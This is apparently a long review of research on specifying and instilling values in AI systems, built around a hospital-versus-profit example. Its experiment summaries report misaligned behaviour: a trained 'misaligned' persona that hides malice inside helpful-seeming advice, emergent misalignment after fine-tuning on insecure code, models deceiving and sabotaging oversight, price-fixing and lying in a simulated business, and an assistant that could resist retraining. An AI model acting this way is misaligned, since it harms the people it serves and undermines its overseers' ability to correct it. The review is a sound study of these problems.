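How easily a feature can be measured influences whether designers leave it out of an AI system's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is straightforward to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely challenging. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy that the system optimizes, and the total value of all four features at first rises and then falls. The same eventual decline occurs for every pair of features they could have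 chosen, so measurability doesn't cause the loss by itself.

Profit combines many different things into one figure, so the owner needs fewer separate measures. Many mistakes also reduce profit eventually, so if the AI saves money by neglecting repairs, the breakdowns will appear in later accounts. But if the hospital's AI neglects loneliness, that may never appear in any record. Regularly updating the proxy is therefore likely to work better for profit than for welfare, even with the same engineers and software.

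This advantage comes from the target being measurable, not from its being selfish. A charity can count the children it vaccinates, which is a benign target, while an owner who wants her company to be admired in a century has a selfish target that can't be counted. The engineers would probably find it easier to move from profit to vaccinations than from profit to everything that makes a patient's life go well.

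Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a safe objective would need when the designer's preferences are complex. They compare two uninformed AIs. One acts at random, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is extremely capable but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. Their main theorem has the form

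information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when the threshold is far above what an AI with an arbitrary goal would achieve. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible and so has to provide for many of them.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, and the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases require far more. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They do not measure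 these quantities, so the theorem is better evidence of what makes a target require more information than of how much information human welfare requires.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting an AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be huge. But they leave other forms of generalisation for later work, and a language model that has learned what cruelty is may recognise it in situations very different from its examples. The assumption also fails for very simple targets, since someone who wants only diamonds can say so in a sentence. This supports the view that narrow targets are easier to specify, although a company owner who wants profit but would hate most ways of maximising it doesn't have a narrow target.

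They apply their conclusion to rewards from human feedback and from constitutions, as long as the objective scores outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating a good doctor. This complicates Gabriel's comparison, because the outcome-based values that suit reinforcement learning best are also the ones for which a small omission can be most dangerous in a very capable AI. The hospital could accept the safer kind of objective, but it would then be less likely to discover treatments that no doctor knows.

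Marklund and colleagues also prove that an AI can do some good with very little information about what people want, if something limits how strongly it optimises. Developers often impose such a limit by keeping a model close to its pretrained behaviour or stopping training early. So an imperfect measure of welfare might serve a hospital well while its AI is only moderately capable, but become dangerous after an upgrade.

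### Describing how to find the values

Another way to deal with complicated values is to describe a procedure for finding them and make its result the target. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). As *Positive Alignment* (2026) explains it, a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more and had longer to think. It should act on that rather than on people's present wishes, because people are often confused, ignorant or self-destructive.

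This approach is attractive because the description can stay short however complicated the values are. Nobody has to list every good that a proxy might omit, since people who had thought for long enough would presumably remember the dying. The target could also include rights or fair treatment without anyone converting them into points. Soares similarly suggests aiming an AI at people's considered goals.

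The description is short because it leaves the hard work to the AI. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that the proposal requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows one reason this is difficult. To work out what the patient who refused chemotherapy would want if she made no mistakes, the AI must first know which of her beliefs and fears are mistakes. Somebody has to supply the normative assumptions, and an error in them would affect every conclusion the AI reached.

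People may also disagree no matter how much they reflect. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that coherent extrapolated volition doesn't require everyone to agree about everything. It still needs enough agreement to guide an AI, however. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help people discover. These are serious doubts about a single target for the whole world, but a hospital could manage with much less agreement, such as agreement on who may decide for an unconscious patient.

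*Position* proposes instead to fix a few constraints, including honesty, accuracy and predictable rules, and to leave the rest to people with different values. It defends these constraints as means that almost any set of goals requires. In its example, an AI concludes that wiser people would approve of some lies told out of kindness. The AI would tell those lies under coherent extrapolated volition, but the fixed constraint would forbid them. The constraint is simpler to check, because doctors can test whether a statement to a patient was true but cannot test what humanity would want after a thousand years of thought. However, the constraints leave open most of what it means to treat a patient well.

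An indirect target would make the company's method easier to reuse. Engineers who had written a formula for profit would have to start again to write one for welfare. If they had instead built an AI that works out what its owner would want after careful thought, they could adapt it to do the same for patients, but they would have to replace their assumptions about which decisions are mistakes and find a fair way to combine the wishes of patients who disagree.

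## Experiments that train different values with the same method

A reader of the debate between Soares and Turner proposed training many AIs with different rewards to learn how well developers can steer an AI's values. Researchers have run similar experiments on small language models. They train the models to adopt personas, which are consistent characters with apparent values, and describe each persona in a constitution.

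### Eleven characters from one procedure

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three openly available models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on 11 personas. Eight are mostly about manner, such as "sarcastic", "poetic" and "sycophantic". The other three are about values. The "flourishing" persona tells people hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. The "loving" persona is gentle and cares about all living beings. The "misaligned" persona hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

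The procedure has three stages:

1. *Writing a constitution.* The researchers write about ten statements in the first person. One of those for the misaligned persona describes "a quiet pleasure in causing harm".
2. *Distillation.* A larger model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization then trains the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own.
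3. *Introspection.* The small model writes about its own character, for example in letters and diary entries, and holds conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers train it on 12,000 of these texts, which add details that the constitution left out.

Models often describe their own character unreliably, so the researchers tested what the models chose to do. They gave a model two traits from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then replied to an ordinary user's request, and another model judged which trait the reply showed. The researchers calculated a score for each trait from 25,000 replies, with the rating system used for chess players.

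The flourishing and loving constitutions both made Llama less inclined to be arrogant. The flourishing constitution also made it emphasize ethics more and flattery less, while the loving constitution gave it a gentler, more contemplative manner. The misaligned constitution made it more argumentative and less remorseful. The same procedure can therefore move a model in opposite directions, depending on the values in the constitution.

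Training on the loving constitution also made the three models more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 would mean that they ranked every trait in the same order. This suggests that the method can produce similar results on different pretrained models. It isn't evidence that the method would work for other values, because all three models were trained on the same constitution.

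To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, then used a classifier to identify the persona from each reply. Models that only had the constitution in their instructions often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models stayed in character more reliably on average. In another test, the original model answered a request and the trained model replied when the user wrote "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it makes no mistakes, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the introspection stage, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84.

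### Whether malice was as easy to instil as love

Each of those scores is an average over all 11 personas, which could hide a weak one. With an average of 0.95, one persona could score as low as 0.45 if the other ten were perfect. The coherence results have the same limitation. A judging model compared the trained models with models that had the constitution only in their instructions, and rated the trained ones more coherent in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. These averages don't show whether the misaligned persona was harder to instil than the loving one.

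The three personas that are about values do score differently on tests of general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 67% to 54% with the misaligned persona, but only to 64% with flourishing and 65% with loving. The larger drop may mean that the training worked, because under its constitution the misaligned persona is supposed to give plausible but misleading advice, and many of the training examples were subtly wrong. Qwen's MMLU score barely changed, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 55% to 36% with the misaligned persona and to about 48% with flourishing and loving. A hospital that trains an AI to be caring may therefore also make it less accurate.

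The misaligned persona could be subtle. When a user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, Llama gave a reply that many people would take for ordinary counselling. It sympathised, asked which parts of the marriage felt most suffocating, and offered to explore whether there was any real reason to continue it.

Subtle malice is also hard to measure. The list of 144 traits includes "ethical" and "loving" but not "cruel" or "deceptive", so the preference test could detect a model moving away from kindness but not one choosing deceit. Maiya and colleagues instilled malice with the same steps and similar amounts of data as kindness, but their results don't show whether they instilled it as firmly.

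### Four moral theories and one set of requests

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, made a more controlled comparison. They started with Mistral 7B, a small model, and trained it to follow instructions without any training in safety. It gave harmful answers to 92% of their test requests, which came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for help with things like weapons, cybercrime and harassment. They then wrote four constitutions with ten articles each:

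- *Consequentialist*: the right action is the one that brings about the best outcome.
- *Deontological*: some acts are wrong whatever their benefits, and nobody may treat a person merely as a means.
- *Virtue-ethical*: the AI should reason and act excellently, and helping people is good because it exercises the AI's virtues.
- *Subordinate*: humans set the goals, and the AI's role is to carry them out. This one adapts Aristotle's account of the "natural slave".

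For every constitution, the researchers took the same kind of harmful request and the original model's answer to it. In three rounds, a much larger model criticised the answer by the constitution's standards and rewrote it. One request asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. All four final answers were refusals, but the consequentialist one warned of lost trust within the team, while the deontological one appealed to the co-worker's dignity and rights.

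Each model then trained on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many kinds of harm in the broad version, only harassment in one narrow version, and only illegal acts in the other. The table gives the share of harmful answers on 240 HarmBench requests.

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
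|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue-ethical | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

All four constitutions made the model far safer, even when the training covered only one kind of harm. Del Pinal and colleagues call this "emergent alignment", by analogy with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

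After broad training, however, the subordinate model gave harmful answers more than three times as often as the virtue-ethical one. HarmBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and an AI whose purpose is to carry out people's goals has less reason to refuse than one that treats its own flourishing as its ultimate good. The subordinate model's constitution does limit obedience to "lawful and reasoned commands", so some of its harmful answers were probably failures by its own standard. Others may have come from training that successfully instilled worse values. Comparing harm rates alone can't show whether the training failed to instill the intended values or those values were a poor choice.

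### Projectability

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which patterns people can reasonably extend, or "project", from cases they have seen to cases they haven't. Every emerald examined so far is green. The same evidence fits the theory that emeralds are green until 2100 and blue afterwards, but nobody would project that pattern. Training examples raise the same problem. Five hundred refusals to help with harassment fit both the rule "don't help people hurt each other" and the rule "don't help with insults".

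Del Pinal and colleagues use "projectability" to mean how well an alignment approach keeps performing as expected when the tests move further from the training examples. Their main finding is that constitutions can rank differently on projectability than on performance on familiar kinds of requests. With broad training, the virtue-ethical model was the safest, and the consequentialist and deontological models were about equally safe. When the training covered only harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest.

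The change was sharper for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Among the four models with broad training, the consequentialist one gave harmful answers to these requests most often (13.8%), but among the four trained only on harassment, the consequentialist one did so least often (31.9%). The researchers had checked 700 candidate requests for the harassment set and removed the two that involved such weapons, so the models had to apply what they had learned about harassment to a new subject.

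But the consequentialist constitution didn't always project well. After broad training, the consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical models all gave harmful answers to 3% to 5% of requests for misinformation. After training only on illegal acts, the consequentialist model's rate rose to 24%, compared with 15% for the deontological model and 13% for the virtue-ethical one. How well a constitution projects therefore depends on the training examples and the new situations the AI faces.

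Some of these differences could be due to chance. The consequentialist model's lead after harassment training, 18.5% against 22.0%, comes to about eight requests out of 240, and only 42 of the requests concerned chemical and biological weapons. The significance tests count five answers to the same request as separate trials, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of constitution and training set. The subordinate model's last place overall in all three versions is more certain than the exact order of the others.

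Even so, the experiment is a useful warning for the hospital. If the engineers write two constitutions, test them on the kinds of cases they used in training, and keep the one that does better, they might reject the one that would serve patients better in an epidemic.

The researchers also tested whether each model had acquired the moral outlook described in its constitution or just a general habit of refusing. They showed each model 360 statements about ethics and deference to authority, and asked whether it would say each one. The table shows how often each model agreed with its constitution's outlook.

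| Constitution | Before training | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 61% | 82% | 84% | 75% |
| Deontological | 63% | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| Virtue-ethical | 93% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Subordinate | 57% | 33% | 68% | 63% |

Learning to refuse harassment in a consequentialist's words made the model more utilitarian in general and much less deontological. A shared "good assistant" character would not explain this. But the same training had very different effects on different outlooks. The model already agreed with virtue ethics 93% of the time, so training could add little. Broad training on the subordinate constitution made the model less likely to endorse deference, mostly because it hedged. It openly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deference, but it seldom disagreed with anything else either.

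The deontological model endorsed deontology far more often after narrow training than after broad training, although broad training made it safer. An AI can therefore become safer without taking on more of the outlook in its constitution. This test also relies on self-reports, a kind of evidence that Maiya and colleagues tried to avoid.

Del Pinal and colleagues expect a constitution to generalize poorly if pretraining has not given the model a clear picture of someone who lives by it. This follows from the persona selection model, the theory that later training mostly selects and refines characters the model has already learned to imitate. They also warn against combining the best examples from several constitutions. A hospital might use consequentialist examples for allocating beds and deontological ones for consent, but it would be hard to predict which outlook would guide the AI in a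 case neither set covered.

### Training an AI to dislike risk

MacAskill suggested that an AI with the wrong goal might still be safe to live with if it disliked risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil this dislike in four models. Unlike compassion or virtue, their target has an exact formula. The AI should value a gain of x dollars as

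u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

With this formula, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. A coin flip for $100 is worth the same as a certain $38, so the AI should prefer a certain $40 to the flip. But it should still take good gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. For large sums, the formula becomes extreme. An AI that followed it exactly would take a certain $1,000 over a 99.99% chance of unlimited wealth and a 0.01% chance of nothing. If a misaligned AI had such preferences, people could afford to pay it not to rebel.

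The training was similar to the distillation stage in *Open Character Training*, but each model learned from a copy of itself. The copy had the constitution in its instructions, and the model learned to match the copy's choice of words. The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a research budget. None of these resembled the main test, which offered a menu of gambles with exact probabilities.

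With the constitution in their instructions, all four models behaved similarly. Training the constitution into them worked much better for the two Gemma models, which nearly matched their teachers, than for the two Qwen models. The Gemma models' caution carried over strongly from money to computing time, and more weakly to saving lives and to a user's money. The weaker carryover may be partly due to the constitution, under which the AI should be cautious with its own resources but follow the user's preferences about the user's resources.

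Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the decision in a longer task or requiring the model to act through a software tool. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of these cases on average, while models trained directly on the menu format did so in only 46% to 57%. This supports the idea that describing a character can work better in unfamiliar situations than showing an AI the right answers. But the 90% and 95% were the best results from 12 versions of the constitution, and on the Gemma models the menu-trained versions did at least as well. The larger Gemma model also overshot and was too cautious on every question close to the point where a gamble becomes worth taking.

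The clearest side effect was that all four models became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward to a larger one later, though the constitution did not include this preference. Their attitudes to power changed only modestly, their interest in wealth hardly changed, and their expressed desire for survival rose in some models and fell in others. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original scores on average.

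A preference for immediate rewards might do no harm in an AI that only trades on its own account, but it could lead a hospital's AI to neglect vaccinations and check-ups. The experiment did not test this, but it does show that engineers need to check for side effects as well as for the value they meant to instil.

### What it costs to change the target

In these experiments, the researchers could specify a new target with very little work. Dhoot and colleagues wrote a constitution for a risk-seeking AI largely by editing the risk-averse one, for instance by changing "diminishing" to "increasing". Maiya and colleagues used the same pipeline for all 11 personas. When they instead tried to produce the personas by directly altering the models' internal activity, they had to adjust the strength by hand, to 0.7 for Llama and 525 for Gemma.

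Writing a constitution that works takes more effort than writing one that describes the target. Maiya and colleagues revised theirs after testing early models. Dhoot and colleagues found that statements about what the AI is, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than rules about what to do in particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The hospital's engineers might therefore need to try several descriptions of a good carer before they can judge whether their method works for care.

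To compare profit and welfare fairly, researchers would also have to train the models long enough for delayed improvements to appear. The Gemma models changed little over roughly the first two million tokens (words or fragments of words) and then improved sharply. If the researchers training them had stopped early, they might have concluded that these models could not learn to be risk-averse.

The low cost also depends on having a teacher model that can already demonstrate the target values. A large language model can imitate a loving assistant, a malicious one or a follower of Kant because human writing contains many examples of each. It would be a less reliable teacher on questions where doctors disagree. The teacher also has to keep its own values out of the examples. Del Pinal and colleagues chose a larger model with little safety training because one with more safety training might have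 mixed its own values into the answers. A hospital could face the same problem if it used the company's profit-seeking AI to write its training examples.

### What happens when the training fails

None of these experiments measured harm to real people, so they give only indirect evidence on whether failures are equally harmful under different targets. When the personas in *Open Character Training* broke down, the models tended to revert to ordinary helpful assistants. A user who wanted a poetic answer got a plain one, and a user of the misaligned model got better advice than its constitution called for. The Mistral model had no safe character to revert to, because before its safety training it would help with almost anything. The harm from a failure therefore depends partly on what the AI was like before. If the hospital had converted the company's AI, for example, a lapse might lead it to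 treat patients as customers.

An average harm rate can also hide the most dangerous failures, because HarmBench counts each harmful answer equally, whether it is an insult or a recipe for nerve gas. The virtue-ethical model trained only on harassment gave harmful answers to 1% of harassment requests and 44% of requests about chemical and biological weapons.

The models had between 4 billion and 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable systems probably have, and most tests consisted of a single reply or a follow-up. The money in the risk experiments was imaginary. The results are good evidence about how small models respond and choose in short exchanges, but much weaker evidence about an AI that runs a hospital for years, or about Soares's worry that an AI might revise its goals when it reflects on them.

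Even if an AI behaved consistently, its behavior would not show which goal it has. The misaligned constitution tells the AI to avoid open hostility and keep up the appearance of a helpful partner. A nurse who asked that AI for help with next week's rota could easily mistake it for the loving one.

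## Why language models take on some values more easily than others

Del Pinal and colleagues trained a small model on four constitutions. Its answers already agreed with most of the virtue-ethical outlook before this training, but the training did poorly at instilling the subordinate outlook. One possible reason is that the text the model first learned from describes many people trying to be good and very few who live by Aristotle's account of the natural slave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind this explanation. If the theory is correct, the hospital's chances depend partly on which characters people have written about.

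### Choosing from a cast of characters

To predict the next words of a story, a language model has to keep track of what the characters know and want. In one example from Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, a pretrained model completes a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference.

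Pretraining on novels, speeches and online arguments teaches a language model to imitate a very large number of characters. According to the persona selection model, later training picks one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. The language model is something like an author, and the chatbot that people talk to is one of the author's characters.

Research on the internal activity of these networks gives the theory some support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that go with a trait and that researchers can add to a model to bring the trait out. It reports that these patterns form early in pretraining, and that patterns taken from that stage still change the behavior of the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues also cite work on a pattern that distinguishes the assistant in finished models.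 The same pattern exists in the pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

### What the theory predicts about transfer

For any training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of this idea, the model treats examples as evidence, in the way that a statistician would:

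odds after training = odds before training × how many times likelier the examples are under the target character than under its rival

Suppose a hospital wants its AI to behave like a devoted nurse instead of a generic assistant, and the nurse is ten times as likely as the assistant to produce each training example. If the pretrained model starts with odds of 1 to 10 for the nurse over the assistant, two examples will bring the odds to 10 to 1. A much rarer character, with starting odds of one to a million, would need seven examples to reach the same odds. If the target character were only 1% more likely than the assistant to produce each example, the nurse would need 463 examples and the rarer character 1,620.

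These numbers only illustrate the logic, since Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version somewhat too strong. But by that logic, selecting a rare character need not take many examples. The theory predicts more trouble when the text doesn't contain the character at all, because then the examples have nothing to select. It also predicts trouble when two characters would give the same answers in training. A nurse who is kind to everyone and a nurse who is kind only when her supervisor might read the notes could write identical examples. More of these examples won't distinguish the two, so the model should end up with whichever character was more common in the text.

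A method should therefore transfer best to a target that resembles a familiar character, provided that character would also do what the developer wants in situations the training doesn't cover.

### What a model learned from insecure code

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

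They also trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misconduct largely disappeared. The theory would predict this, because someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but someone who writes them for a class is probably a teacher.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in GPT-4o after training it on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and personal finance. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. A model trained on health advice became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the advice was wrong.

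The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the models received only a score that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misconduct is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

Most answers from such models are still harmless. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the original recipe on an open coding model with 32 billion parameters and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, close to the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues reported for it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that the effect is brittle and changes with seemingly minor properties of the training data.

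### Why the broad change comes more readily

GPT-4o could in principle have learned to write insecure code without changing in any other way. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cite Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broad change is easier to produce than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow change by varying how fast a model learned over the course of training. They found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well and left the model better behaved in general. They may have missed one, but training evidently doesn't produce the narrow change first.

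All 6,000 examples fit a malicious character and a decent person who sabotages only Python programs equally well. According to the persona selection model, the language model takes on the malicious character because human writing contains many such characters and hardly any of the other kind.

Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, and searched about 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly had responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models misbehave less. Several other important features related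 to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Making such characters more active would make the model more likely to give the wrong answers in the training data, so training would make them more active, and the model would also take on the rest of their behaviour.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before any bad training. He had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the differences in its internal activity. These patterns were largely the same in four unrelated subjects. Blocking them while the model trained on bad advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random patterns left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model raised the rate as high as 45.4%.

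This is strong evidence that the patterns matter, but it comes from a single model. Blocking the patterns also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf did not separate the broad change from the narrow one. He also failed to reproduce the original contrast in the model's answers. Misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version framed as education.

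Li and colleagues reject the idea that bad training switches a model to an evil persona. Before any such training, they compared a model's internal activity on new questions with its activity on the training questions. The more similar the activity, the more harmful the model's answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Changing the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, roughly halved the effect on average even though the content stayed the same. When they instead told models to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero, which they take as proof that bad training and acting evil work differently. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another.

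Their results do count against any version of the theory in which a newly selected character takes over equally in every context. A model may adopt a character mainly in conversations that resemble its training. If the hospital taught its AI compassion through conversations with patients, it should check whether the AI also shows compassion when it writes a program to allocate beds.

### Adding a character to the pretraining text

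If the characters a model can play come from its pretraining text, developers can change them by changing the text. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of AI behavior to a model's pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved worse when the descriptions showed AIs behaving badly and better when they showed AIs behaving well.

Stories about AI seem to have had some unintended influence on language models. When Marks and colleagues started a response for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

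Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further and added the character they wanted the assistant to have to the pretraining text. A separate model inserted first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents, split evenly by volume between harmful and benign ones. Each reflection drew on a constitution to comment on the document up to that point. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made the training text only about 0.55% longer. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

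One version of the model was trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining, another only during the final stage, known as midtraining, and a third not at all. All three were then fine-tuned in the same way to act as assistants.

The model that had seen the reflections from the start followed the constitution best. It also did better on moral dilemmas that nobody had written the training data to cover. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get it. This model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the late-starting model and the one without reflections put learning and creativity first. The advantage of starting early was larger in the bigger models:

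| Advantage of reflections from the start over reflections only in midtraining | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |

Jailbreaks are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful. Adding the reflections late worked at least as well against them as adding the reflections early. Refusing harmful requests may be a fairly shallow habit that developers can add near the end, whereas a model's priorities are harder to change by then.

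The early start kept most of its advantage on the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning examples resembled the character in the reflections. Minder and colleagues call this link "persona binding". In one test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had seen reflections from the start still cited the missing article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, but the model without reflections never did. The voice of the reflections also mattered, as smaller models trained on third-person reflections followed the constitution barely better than those with ordinary pretraining.

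Minder and colleagues conclude that later training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. They tried one kind of later training on small models, and judged the models' values from the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice answers. Dhoot and colleagues, by contrast, gave two Gemma models an unusual attitude to risk without changing their pretraining. Their experiment used only one constitution, though, so it can't show whether other values would have been harder to instil.

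The result is mixed for the hospital. The company's engineers could reuse the same procedure with a new constitution, and the extra text is cheap. But they would have to pretrain a model again, which costs far more than fine-tuning one. If the company had trained a profit-seeking character into its AI from the start of pretraining, the hospital would have another reason not to buy that AI and convert it.

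### Whether goodness or familiarity makes the difference

An optimist could take this as good news about benign values in particular. A kind, competent professional is one of the most familiar characters in human writing, and such a character behaves consistently, so training on a few kinds of case may be enough to bring out the rest of the character's behavior. Del Pinal and colleagues' models became safer in general after learning to refuse only one kind of harm.

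The company's target may be harder for a model to take on, because few people in books bargain ruthlessly with every supplier but are scrupulously honest with their employer. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. If the company rewarded this conduct, the theory implies that its AI would become more dishonest in general and might start lying to the owners.

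In a remedy called inoculation prompting, developers change the training request so that it explicitly asks for the bad behavior. The model is then less likely to generalise the behavior, because it looks like obedience. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting and not bullying. The company's engineers would need techniques like this to keep ruthlessness from spreading to other situations. The hospital mostly wants kindness to spread as widely as possible, so moving from profit to welfare might be easier than moving the other way.

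The evidence that language models take on familiar characters more easily is much stronger than the evidence that they take on good ones more easily. Malicious characters are familiar too, and training on 6,000 flawed programs was enough to produce one. Tice and colleagues could push an assistant toward either good or bad behavior. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing good and bad characters that are equally common in the text, and none of these experiments does that.

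Some traits people want in a benign AI are also unfamiliar. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with shutdown or modification, coordinating with many copies of oneself, and lacking a lasting memory. They recommend adding characters with these traits to the training text because fiction contains so few. A devoted nurse might be a poor model for an AI that has to accept being switched off mid-shift. Marks and colleagues also expect an assistant that dislikes helping with harmful requests to dislike retraining that would make it comply. A good character could therefore be easy to instil and then resist correction, which would be a serious problem if the hospital had got some of its values wrong.

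### Whether the advantage will last

Some values may be easier to instil only because of how developers currently build AI. Systems have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning from a random starting point, without any human examples. These systems have no human characters to draw on. If engineers built a hospital's AI this way, teaching it to act like a kind nurse would be no easier than teaching it any other pattern of behaviour.

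Language models could also move away from their characters as developers do more training after pretraining. Marks and colleagues think this could happen if AIs work in settings with no human equivalent, such as reading industrial sensors or genomic data, or directly running hundreds of factories. But reusing a character is a simple way for a network to learn what developers want, and each generation of models adds more text about AI assistants for the next one to learn from. Developers greatly increased later training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues have the impression that the theory did not become a worse guide that year, though they are uncertain whether it will hold up as well in the future.

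Reinforcement learning experiments by Wang and colleagues give the theory some further support. After training that rewarded wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning it writes before answering. But these were short runs on narrow tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it did not become broadly misaligned, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Minder and colleagues have not tested whether the values they introduced during pretraining would survive reinforcement learning.

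Later training can do more than select which character a model plays. It can also carry that character's preferences into text the model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads would mean a question about dice and tails would mean helping to poison a city's water. Continuing the message as the user, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

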